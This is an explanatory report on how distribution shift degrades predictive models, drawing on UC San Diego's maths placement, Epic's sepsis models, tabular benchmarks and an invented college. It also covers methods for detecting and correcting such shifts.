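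The department also introduced a concept shift into the training data by changing the cut-off for Math 3C between the 2023 and 2024 classes. Across the two classes combined, 9.8% of students placed into Math 2 or 3B. A model calibrated to that average would have predicted about 766 such students in the 2025 class, if the mix of files had stayed the same, but there were 921. With the same proportional error, a class planned to contain 300 remedial students would contain about 360. (These figures cover all entrants, whereas the index covers only some majors.) The check on 2025 entrants should reveal such a gap, but a better remedy would be to use the 2023 students' exam scores to work out where the 2024 cut-offs would have placed them.

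Applicants may also react to the index. Someone who expects a poor one could apply for a major without calculus and try to switch later. The model's data would not include that behaviour, since nobody had a reason for it in 2023.

Using the index would also create selective labels. To measure the resulting bias, the workgroup suggested admitting a small random sample without using the index, which university policy allows for up to 2% of admitted students. That would be around 620 offers, and about 155 of those students would enrol, since UCSD enrols about a quarter of those it admits. If the index would have rejected one in ten of the students who enrolled, the university would get about 16 useful results a year. A placement rate estimated from so few students has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so UCSD would need several years of sampling to get a useful estimate.

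### The 2026 entrants

UCSD changed its selection for 2026 but has not said publicly that it used the Math Index. In its March *End-of-Quarter Updates* (2026), the UC San Diego Academic Senate announced that it had worked to implement some of the workgroup's key suggestions but did not say which. The chair expected a "meaningful decline" in Math 2 and 3B placements and better preparation among students heading for the hardest calculus courses, but wrote that a full assessment would have to wait until autumn.

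The only figures reported since then come from a Reddit screenshot of the September booking system, described in The College Investor's *UC San Diego's Remedial Math Class Is Full* (2026). Both Math 2 sections were full, with 190 seats in total, and there were 175 names on the waiting lists. If no name appears twice, about 365 students wanted the course that term. That is fewer than the 665 who placed into Math 2 in 2025, but the two numbers measure different things, since some students may take the course in a later term. The screenshot also leaves out Math 3B, so it doesn't show whether the new selection worked.

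### The review of admissions tests

The workgroup's majority also asked UC to reconsider standardised tests. UCSD's maths department has found for more than two decades that the SAT maths score is the best single predictor of placement, and that the ACT is equally good. It regards an SAT maths score above 600 as an accurate predictor of success in Math 3C.

In 2020, UC's governing board, the Regents, voted to drop the tests from admissions, against the advice of a faculty task force. In 2021, a settlement in a civil-rights lawsuit barred the university from using the scores in admissions at all, according to LA School Report. *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that roughly 3,000 current and former UC professors signed open letters in early summer 2026 asking for the tests back. UC has about 26,000 faculty.

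The evidence from the whole UC system is mixed. Bendell (2026) reports in *UC students are increasingly failing introductory math courses* that the number of first-year students failing introductory maths has doubled in five years. Yet first-year grades and the share of students who return for a second year have both gone up, although the 2020 task force had warned that dropping the tests could lower them. Neither increase is much evidence about maths in particular, because grades can rise through inflation and most first-year students take no introductory calculus or preparatory maths.

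In *Undergraduate admissions policies*, the University of California argues that the maths results don't show that its testing policy caused the failures. It began collecting course-level data only in 2020, so it has no figures from before the pandemic, and lenient grading in 2020–21 makes that year a doubtful baseline. About 40% of 2025 entrants took introductory calculus or a course leading up to it. Of these, 84% passed with a C or better, and the other 16% made up about 6.5% of the entering class.

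These objections are fair, but they mean that UC cannot use the same data to show that dropping the tests did no harm. Bringing the tests back would give admissions staff a maths measure that doesn't depend on each school's grading. To learn how much this measure adds to the information in transcripts, UCSD would need scores from a whole intake, because students who volunteer a score now may well be those with good ones.

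In June 2026 UC's faculty admissions board, BOARS, approved a plan for one workgroup on tests and another on required school courses. The UC Academic Senate's *Policies and Partnerships Roadmap* (2026) sets out the plan. The Senate has since cut the time for the testing review by about half. BOARS must deliver its report on tests by February 12, 2027, and the Regents want a recommendation by June. Applicants for autumn 2027 do not have to submit scores, and UC has made no decision about autumn 2028.

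## Measured losses in hospitals and other deployed systems

Shift is easier to measure in hospitals than in colleges. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient developed the condition a model predicted. Hundreds of hospitals also run the same commercial models, so researchers can compare one model's results across many sites. One of the most studied of these predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in American hospitals.

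### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released the model in 2018. It uses regression to calculate a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and a hospital can set it to alert staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.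 The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Part of the 0.13 to 0.20 fall in the Epic sepsis model's AUC came from a change in how sepsis was labelled, not from distribution shift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened. The model also used antibiotics as a feature, so some of its apparent accuracy may have come from recognising patients doctors were already treating.

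A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on which definition of sepsis is used as the label. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's revised model silently during 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. For the same patients and predictions, the AUC was 0.89 under the research definition used to train the model, 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the one for public-health surveillance. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

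The label cannot explain all the differences in performance, though. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 11 sets of results for the original sepsis model. Nine came from a single study of nine hospitals. That study presumably used one definition of sepsis throughout, yet its AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

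| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, original version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of these gaps come from testing on narrower groups of patients. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, while the third covered a general population aged 65 and over and found an AUC of 0.82. Ranking people is harder when they have similar risks, just as school grades predict less among students UCSD has already selected by grades.

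Hospitals also differ in which tests their staff order, and when. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions. Ignoring the pattern of testing made the models worse at predicting death and less transferable, and modelling it alongside survival gave better results.

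### The revised sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It is built from decision trees, and each health system can refit it to its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had refitted it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

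| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original model's AUC at the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. But no single threshold would suit all four. The researchers suggest that the model is better at predicting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital, and the mix of the two kinds varies between sites. If so, part of the variation in performance is covariate shift.

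The first column counts all visits with sepsis. The other figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis diagnosis, which would make the predictions partly self-confirming. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which is some evidence against a large effect.

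The study can't show how much the refitting helped. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local refitting on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86, well within the range of the refitted versions. However, that figure uses only one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. When the researchers assessed the scores hour by hour, as a doctor would see them, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right.

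### Training in some places and testing in others

Benchmarks for distribution shift divide a dataset by place, year or type of person. Researchers train a model on some of the groups, then test it on held-out records from those groups and on records from groups left out of training. The loss is the difference between the two results.

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, popularised this design, mainly for images and text. One of its tasks is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models did substantially worse on the unfamiliar groups, and methods meant to resist shift did not close the gap. WILDS sorts its tasks by how the groups differ, so its results do not show whether covariate, label or concept shift predicts the losses.

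In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) did the same for tables of records, the kind of data a college has. The benchmark contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The losses below are for well-tuned models built from decision trees.

| Outcome to predict | How the test group differs | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
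| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Diabetic patient is readmitted within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Citizen votes | Region | 2.6 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The researchers included only tasks with a statistically significant loss, so the table shows how large losses can be but not how common they are. Across 19 types of model, losses were larger where the share of each outcome had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). The losses had no clear relationship with the measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

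WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, seems to show the opposite. In most of its pairs of populations with large losses, over half the loss came from a change in P(Y|X). Both findings can be true, because TableShift counts any change in the share of outcomes, whatever caused it. At the invented college, the supervised final cut the overall pass rate from 63.5% to 53% without changing anyone's score. TableShift would record this as a change in the label and WhyShift as a change in P(Y|X). There is still some disagreement about the remaining losses, since Gardner and colleagues found hints in an exploratory analysis that these come more from covariate shift than from concept shift.

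### Models pretrained on many tables

Newer models such as TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. A college would supply its past students' records and the new students' features, and the model would return predictions without further training. TabPFN became known for its performance on small datasets, which makes it attractive for placement. But the old and new cases in each artificial dataset always come from the same distribution, so the pretraining does not prepare these models for shift.

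In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured changes in accuracy under 14 shifts. Half of the shifts lowered accuracy by less than 4.8 percentage points. Among the others, accuracy fell by 8.9 points on Camelyon17, the tissue images used in WILDS, and by 15.6 points on heart-disease records. The largest drop, 83.5 points, was on a forest survey whose test data came from different elevations than the training data.

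On two datasets accuracy went up, by 9.4 points in one case. The task there was to predict who had a high income, and the new cases were women, fewer of whom did. Predicting a low income was therefore right more often. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that covers gains and losses alike:

loss of accuracy = average over old cases of (r − 1) × e

Here r is the case's importance weight, and e is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. A shift lowers accuracy only if it makes the cases that the model gets wrong more common. After the neighbouring college closed, r at the invented college was 1.67 for Low scorers, 0.875 for Middle scorers and 0.5 for High scorers. Before the closure, the college's rule was wrong about 120 Low, 140 Middle and 45 High scorers per 1,000 students, so the formula gives 80 − 17.5 − 22.5 = 40 extra errors per 1,000, which lowers accuracy from 69.5% to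 65.5%. Accuracy would have risen if the closure had brought in more High scorers instead.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models on three TableShift tasks. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest drop when the models predicted lead poisoning in children from households at a different poverty level. On the loan task, where the decision trees had lost 22.6 points of accuracy, the pretrained models' AUC fell only moderately. The two results come from different models and different measures, and a change in the share of borrowers who repay can greatly reduce accuracy while barely affecting AUC. As in TableShift, models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better after the shift, but pretraining gave no special protection.

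Average losses can also be small compared with the differences between groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), which used three populations labelled AZ, MA and MI, TabPFN's average score fell from 79.6 to 78.2 when its training and test records came from different populations. Its score for the worst-served group was already 66.8 without this shift and fell to 64.2 with it.

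### One prognosis at six surgical centres

Of the medical studies, the one by Bertsimas and colleagues is closest in scale to a college. Its cohorts had between 70 and 1,058 patients, and its models used seven features. All the patients had undergone surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Among those treated by surgery alone, the share still free of cancer after five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins to 62% in Graz, Austria.

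A model trained at Johns Hopkins was well calibrated in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where outcomes were about as poor as in its training data. Its predictions there differed from the observed risks by less than 10 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 35 points in Graz. Researchers who had tested it only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have concluded that it worked well outside Johns Hopkins.

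The difference in average outcomes between two centres predicted the error well, with a correlation of 0.80. A comparison that also included the patients' features did no better. Both results come from repeated comparisons among a handful of centres, so they are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. The design also can't separate the effect of a different mix of patients from that of different outcomes for similar patients.

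A model could also be well calibrated but of little use. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, another centre with good outcomes, but it gave nearly every patient there a risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who needed further treatment was hardly better than treating everyone.

### What applies to student placement

A college that buys a placement model is in much the same position as Michigan Medicine. It needs to know how the seller defined success, because a model trained to predict any passing grade will look worse at a college that requires a C, even if the students are identical. Before borrowing another college's model, it can compare the two colleges' pass rates in the course, which takes a few minutes. It should also set its own cut-off.

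The largest losses are a poor guide for a college that uses its own records. The 34.5-point loss concerned single exercises and came from moving to different schools, whereas such a college usually faces a change of year. Yearly changes can do much less harm. The AUC of the exercise-prediction software that Lee and colleagues tested fell by 0.01 to 0.05 a year. In the retention study, adding older records hurt predictions at only some of the 23 colleges.

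Small cohorts make moderate losses hard to detect. With 1,000 entrants in each of two years, the change in the invented college's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so a fall of less than about four points could easily be chance. Five of TableShift's 15 losses are smaller than that. With 100 entrants a year, a fall would have to be about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance, and only three of the 15 losses are that large.

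Concept shift is probably more likely when a model uses few features. Epic's revised sepsis model uses 66, while a placement rule may use one test score and a grade average, so the rule leaves out far more of what affects the outcome. WhyShift's finding about P(Y|X) is therefore likely to apply to placement, though none of these benchmarks includes a course-placement task.

Colleges also get their results much more slowly. Dutta and colleagues could plot their model's AUC week by week and saw no decline over almost six months. A college that places students in September has nothing to plot until the exams, and if it runs the course once a year, it must wait another year to find out whether a bad result was part of a trend.

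## Detecting a shift and correcting for it

A college can check for a shift when it has its new students' scores in September, when it has made its placements a few days later, and when it has exam results months after that. The later checks reveal more, but by then the students are already in their courses.

### Checking the scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of students at or below any given score. After the neighbouring college closed, 50% of the invented college's entrants scored Low, up from 30%, and 85% scored Low or Middle, up from 70%. The largest gap is therefore 0.20, in the share scoring Low. With 1,000 students in each cohort, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the mix has almost certainly changed. With 20 students in each, the gap would have to exceed 0.43 to meet the same 5% standard.

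The test checks one feature at a time. If maths and reading scores each had the same distribution as before, but students who were strong in maths were now weak in reading, testing the two scores separately would miss the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, the same kind of similarity formula as kernel mean matching, to calculate

average similarity of old pairs + average similarity of new pairs − 2 × average similarity of mixed pairs

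Suppose two students have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same band and 0 otherwise. The discrepancy between the old and new cohorts is the average similarity of pairs within one cohort, plus the same average for the other, minus twice the average for mixed pairs, which have one old student and one new one. It is close to zero if both cohorts come from the same distribution. After the closure, it is 0.34 + 0.395 − 2 × 0.335 = 0.065. Shuffling the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculating the discrepancy each time shows whether chance could explain that value.

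The college can also train a classifier to tell old students from new ones, as it might for importance weighting. It would train the classifier on half of the pooled students and test it on the other half. If the cohorts are the same size, accuracy clearly above 50% means the mix has changed. After the closure, the best classifier would label Low scorers as new and everyone else as old, and it would be right 60% of the time. Staff can then read the files of the students it most confidently labels as new.

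Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated shifts in two sets of small images and counted how often each method detected them.

| Method | 10 new cases | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, on a model's predicted chances | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, on the raw images | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, on the raw images | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
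| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's own predictions worked best, and anyone with a model already has those predictions. But with 100 cases, this method detected only 7% of label shifts created by removing images of one class, and with 1,000 cases only 40%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that classifiers and tests on predictions also beat maximum mean discrepancy in medical imaging. A placement record has far fewer features than an image, so this ranking of methods may not hold for placement records.

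### Checking the placements

Once the college has applied its rule, it can compare the share of students in each course with last year's. With 1,000 students a year, a change of more than about four percentage points is unlikely to be chance. This check can't detect a change in the mix of students within a course. If 100 Middle scorers replaced 100 High scorers, the rule would still send 70% of entrants to the standard course, though fewer of them would pass.

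The table applies several checks to the three shifts that the invented college has been through.

| | Neighbouring college closes | Fewer students are ready | Supervised final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in cumulative scores | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best old-versus-new classifier | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| Share placed in the standard course (70% before) | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| Middle band's pass rate (65% before) | 65% | 42% | 50% |
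| Bands now on the wrong side of the cut-off | None | Middle | Middle |

The closure causes by far the largest change in scores and placements, but the rule still places every band in the right course. The supervised final changes neither scores nor placements, but the rule then places a whole band in the wrong course.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar mismatch on real data. They tried 15 existing detectors, none of which used new outcomes, on 14 shifted datasets, and set each detector to raise an alarm 5% of the time when nothing had changed. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, raised an alarm almost every time on five of the seven datasets where the shift had done little or no harm.

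Their own detector briefly retrains a model's output layers to contradict its original predictions on the new cases while still predicting labelled old cases correctly. If the retraining easily achieves both, the new cases are probably unfamiliar. The better of two versions flagged at least 99% of test batches from six of the seven harmful shifts, but also more than 90% of batches from two of the harmless ones. The researchers had tuned it using data from the known shifts, which a college would not have. They argue that no detector of this type can be perfect, because finding the cases that the model gets wrong requires outcomes.

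The data can shift because of a recording fault even when the students haven't changed, for example if a new transcript system records missing grades as zeros. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a data fault and a real change in the population can look the same in the features but affect the model differently. They reproduce both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes, then measure the model's performance. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

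### Checking the results

After the exams, the college can check calibration in each band and for each group within it. This check can detect the effect of the supervised final, but not errors in bands whose students never take the course or in groups the college doesn't record.

A fall in the pass rate is also hard to detect in small groups. If the true pass rate is 65%, the observed rate among n students has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / n). For 200 students that is 3.4 percentage points, so a fall to 50% is about 4.4 standard errors and almost certainly real. For 20 students the standard error is 10.7 points, so the same fall is only 1.4 standard errors, which happens by chance fairly often.

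Suppose the college investigates whenever a group's pass rate is at least two standard errors below the expected rate. In a group of 20, that means eight passes or fewer. Even if the group's true rate has dropped to 50%, a result that low will occur in only about one year in four. Pooling three years of results gives 60 students, and the same drop is then 2.4 standard errors, enough to prompt an investigation, but by then the college has been placing the group wrongly for three years.

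Checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. A college that checks three bands for each of four groups runs 12 tests, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 46%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by 12, which raises the threshold to about 2.9 standard errors. In a group of 20, only a fall of about 31 points or more would then count as a shift.

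Repeating a single test every year has the same effect, with a 40% chance of a false alarm within ten years. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that limits false alarms over the whole period. It tracks the model's average error since deployment and raises an alarm if that average rises too far above the error under normal conditions. But in a running average, good early years dilute a bad recent one. After four years with a 30.5% error rate and one with 38%, the average is only 32%.

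### Rehearsing on past years

Before using a placement rule, a college can test it on successive past years. It fits the rule to its first three cohorts and tests it on the fourth, then fits it to the first four and tests it on the fifth, and so on. Bergman and colleagues checked their formulas on one later cohort. Testing them on several cohorts would have shown how much accuracy normally varies from year to year, and so how large a drop needs explaining.

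*Matchmaker*, by Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, examines two models used in Microsoft's cloud service. One decides which engineering team should handle a network fault, and the other predicts how heavily a virtual machine will use its processor. Microsoft retrained the first every week and the second every day, but accuracy still dropped at times, by up to 40%.

Each rehearsal, including the choice of features and cut-off, should use only what the college would have known at the time. Rehearsing on past years also can't test a rule against something new. For example, rehearsals on cohorts up to spring 2022 would not have covered anything like ChatGPT.

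### Splitting a loss between its causes

If the neighbouring college closes in the same year that the maths department introduces its supervised final, the rule's error rate rises from 30.5% to 35.5%.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Shared mix | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 50% | 39.5% | 40% | 30% |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | 39.4% | 35% | 50% |
| High | 30% | 15% | 21.1% | 15% | 20% |

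Cai and colleagues developed a way to divide such a loss between a changed mix of people and a changed relationship between features and outcome. The relationship can only be compared for kinds of people who appear in both datasets, so the method uses a shared mix that gives more weight to those kinds. If p and q are a band's old and new shares, its weight in the shared mix is pq/(p + q), rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. When there are many features, the weights come from a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones.

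They then go from the old cohort to the new one in three steps:

- Keep the old error rates and move to the shared mix. The error rises from 30.5% to 32.8%, or 2.3 points.
- Keep the shared mix and switch to the new error rates. The error rises to 35.8%, or 3.0 points.
- Keep the new error rates and move to the new mix. The error falls to 35.5%, or 0.3 points.

By this count, the changed mix cost 2.0 points and the changed relationship 3.0.

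The answer depends on which mix of students one uses for the comparison. *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, by Singh, Xia and colleagues, starts from a standard two-part split, which applies the old error rates to the new mix to find the mix's share of the loss and attributes the rest to the relationship. For this cohort, the split attributes 4.0 points to the mix and only 1.0 to the relationship. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the supervised final made forecasts for Low scorers more accurate, as more of them now fail as predicted, and the new mix has more Low scorers than the shared one. *Why Did the Model Fail?* instead treats the possible causes as players in a cooperative game and divides the loss among them.

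Averages can also hide the students who are worst affected. The Middle band's error rate rose by 15 points while the Low band's fell by 10. To find such groups, Singh and colleagues search first for subgroups with a large loss, then for the features that explain it. In their tests on real data, fixes aimed at those subgroups reduced the loss.

Cai and colleagues use the three steps to choose a remedy. If most of the loss comes in the first step, the old data contain enough cases like the new ones that reweighting may suffice. In one test, they trained a model to predict employment on data with too many people aged 25 or under. It was right 69% of the time in the general population, and reweighting raised that to 80%. A loss in the third step suggests that some people in the new data were rare or absent in training. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right 66% of the time,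 and adding data from all ages raised that to 73%. A loss in the middle step requires collecting new outcomes or adding a missing feature, as when they added education to the West Virginia model.

All of this requires many results from the new cohort. With 1,000 students a year, the invented college could not estimate components this small with confidence.

### When staff act on the predictions

Suppose the college offers tutoring to Middle scorers in the year of the supervised final, and 65% of them pass, though only 50% would have passed without it. The rule predicted 65%, so the calibration check doesn't detect a problem, even though the score now means something different.

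*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in hospitals. A sepsis model called TREWS predicts what will happen to a patient under standard care. Doctors give antibiotics to many of the patients it flags, and nobody learns what would have happened to them otherwise. Hospitals could monitor only untreated patients, but these are mostly people with low predicted risks, and the group changes as doctors' trust in the model changes. Feng and colleagues found that tracking the untreated patients' overall error rate could greatly delay the discovery of a problem.

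They recommend comparing predicted and observed outcomes among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choices about whom to treat are unrelated to how those patients would have fared untreated. It also works if the choices introduce a bias that stays the same over time. If tutors always pick the weaker half of the Middle band, the untutored students might pass at 70% before the new final and 55% after it. Both rates are five points too high for the band as a whole, but the fall of 15 points is correct. If the tutors began choosing at random in the same year, the rate would drop from 70% to 50%, and the college would overestimate the change by five points.

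Under a fixed cut-off, though, the Low band has no untreated students to monitor, so the college would need a lottery or some other source of results.

### Correcting with no information about the new cohort

A college that knows nothing about its next cohort can only train a rule to withstand a range of shifts. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups and minimises the average loss in the worst-off group instead of the average over everyone. The college has to know each student's group during training, but not when it uses the rule.

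In the Middle band, 300 students had continuous schooling and a 75% pass rate, and 100 had interrupted schooling and a 35% pass rate. A rule that uses only scores must give all 400 the same predicted chance of passing. Ordinary training with squared error gives them 65%. Group DRO gives them 50%, where both groups have an average loss of 0.25, and so sends the whole band to the remedial course. If half of the next cohort has had interrupted schooling, the true rate is 55%, and Group DRO's estimate is closer. If the mix stays the same, its estimate is 15 points too low. Group DRO assumes that the next cohort will be some mixture of the groups in the training data, and it accepts less accuracy on the likely mixture to limit the loss on the worst one.

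Invariant risk minimisation uses data from several environments, such as years or schools, and tries to learn a representation of the features for which the same predictor is best in every environment. A college might find that scores from supervised tests predict passing equally well every year while school grades do not, and so rely less on grades. The method assumes that a stable relationship exists and that the environments differ enough to show which relationships are unstable. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts*, doubt that this holds when a shift is the sum of thousands of small social and economic changes. They conclude from earlier benchmarks that neither robust nor invariance-based methods consistently beat ordinary training.

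The WhyShift benchmark supports them on robust training. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including group DRO but not invariant risk minimisation, on seven shifts in tables of records. The DRO methods were competitive on three of the shifts and did worse on the other four, and their results depended heavily on their settings. They improved notably when the researchers chose the settings with data from the new population, but a college that knew nothing about that population would not have such data. Ordinary ensembles of decision trees did well on six of the seven shifts, apparently because they fitted the original data better, since they lost about as much accuracy as other methods when the population changed.

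### Correcting with summary figures

A college may be able to get another institution's averages even if privacy law bars access to the individual records. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, September 2026) describes a method for this situation. The method starts with a model fitted to individual records from one population and needs only subgroup sizes and averages, including average outcomes, from the other.

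Each training record has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would affect the error on that record. In a fitted model, the gradients average out to zero. Zhang and Rothenhäusler use a regression to work out how a record's gradient depends on its subgroup, features and outcome. They combine this with the differences between the two populations' averages to estimate the average gradient in the new population, which shows how to adjust the parameters. The method then takes only part of the full correction, a fraction equal to

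(1/n_old + δ²) / (1/n_old + δ² + 1/n_new)

Here n_old is the number of individual records, n_new is the number of cases behind the summaries, and δ² is the strength of the shift, estimated from how much more the averages differ than they would by chance. With 1,000 old records and summaries of ten new cases, the fraction is 1% if there is no shift and about 50% if δ² is 0.1. With 800 new cases and δ² still at 0.1, it is 99%.

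The method assumes that the shift is made up of many small random changes, which can affect both the mix of cases and the outcomes. Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested it on blood lead levels in the United States, using pairs of survey years at least ten years apart. The original model's mean squared error was 0.107. The correction cut it to 0.074 with summaries of 800 people and to 0.085 with summaries of ten. A version that ignored the shift when setting the fraction cut it only to 0.106 with ten people. Some pairs of years did not fit the random-shift assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it.

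Researchers adapted a neural network trained on Medicare payments to Californian hospitals for use in seven Midwestern states. The adaptation reduced the network's error by 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin but hardly changed it in Missouri and Indiana.

### Correcting with individual features

If the college has the new students' features but not their results, it has to decide which kind of shift it faces. It can then use importance weighting for covariate shift or base-rate correction for label shift.

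Some methods learn a representation in which old and new cases look alike. Cai and colleagues tested one such method on satellite images. It reduced the accuracy lost to the changed mix of cases but increased the accuracy lost to the changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and overall it was no more accurate than ordinary training.

Mallick and colleagues keep a separate model for each past batch of data and choose one for each new case. To choose, they rank the batches by how many records resemble the new case and by how well each batch's model predicts the most recent batch with known outcomes, then combine the two rankings. The method assumes that this most recent batch reflects current conditions. Compared with Microsoft's regular refitting, it improved accuracy by up to 14% for network faults and up to 2% for processor use. A college with one cohort a year would have few batches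 to choose from, and the models for small cohorts would be noisy.

### Correcting with some results

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted chances without changing how it combines the features. The simplest version adds a single constant to everyone's log-odds, as in the correction for label shift. After the supervised final, the invented college would need a constant of about −0.50. The predictions for the three bands would change from 40%, 65% and 85% to 29%, 53% and 77%, close to the true rates of 30%, 50% and 80%. The Middle band would correctly drop below the cut-off.

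A single constant corrects the predictions only if everyone's odds have changed by the same factor. If recent school-leavers in the Middle band still passed at 65% and older entrants at 35%, recalibration would leave both groups with the wrong prediction. The college would have to refit the rule with age as a feature, which requires more results because each group's prediction would then depend largely on that group's own record. It would also have to decide how many past years to include.

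When new results are hard to get, it matters which students a college collects them from. Liu and colleagues added 250 cases from Puerto Rico to the training data of income models built in California. The models improved more when all 250 came from the group where the relationship appeared to have changed most than when the researchers picked them at random. The researchers call this result preliminary. A remedy may also suit only one population. The English-language feature that helped so much in Puerto Rico made no significant difference in South Dakota.

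A college can also use early results. Suppose that 80% of the old cohort's Middle scorers passed a mid-term test. Of those, 75% passed the course, compared with 25% of the rest, so the band's overall pass rate was 65%. If only 50% of this year's Middle scorers pass the mid-term, the college can estimate a pass rate of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 50% before anyone sits the final.

Bansak and colleagues do the same with full models. They use an older cohort to learn how early results and features predict the final outcome. They then apply that model to a more recent cohort whose early results are in, and fit a new model to these predicted outcomes using features alone. The approach assumes the link between early and final results is more stable than the other relationships in the data. It can also fail if the recent cohort was exceptional, as in a pandemic year.

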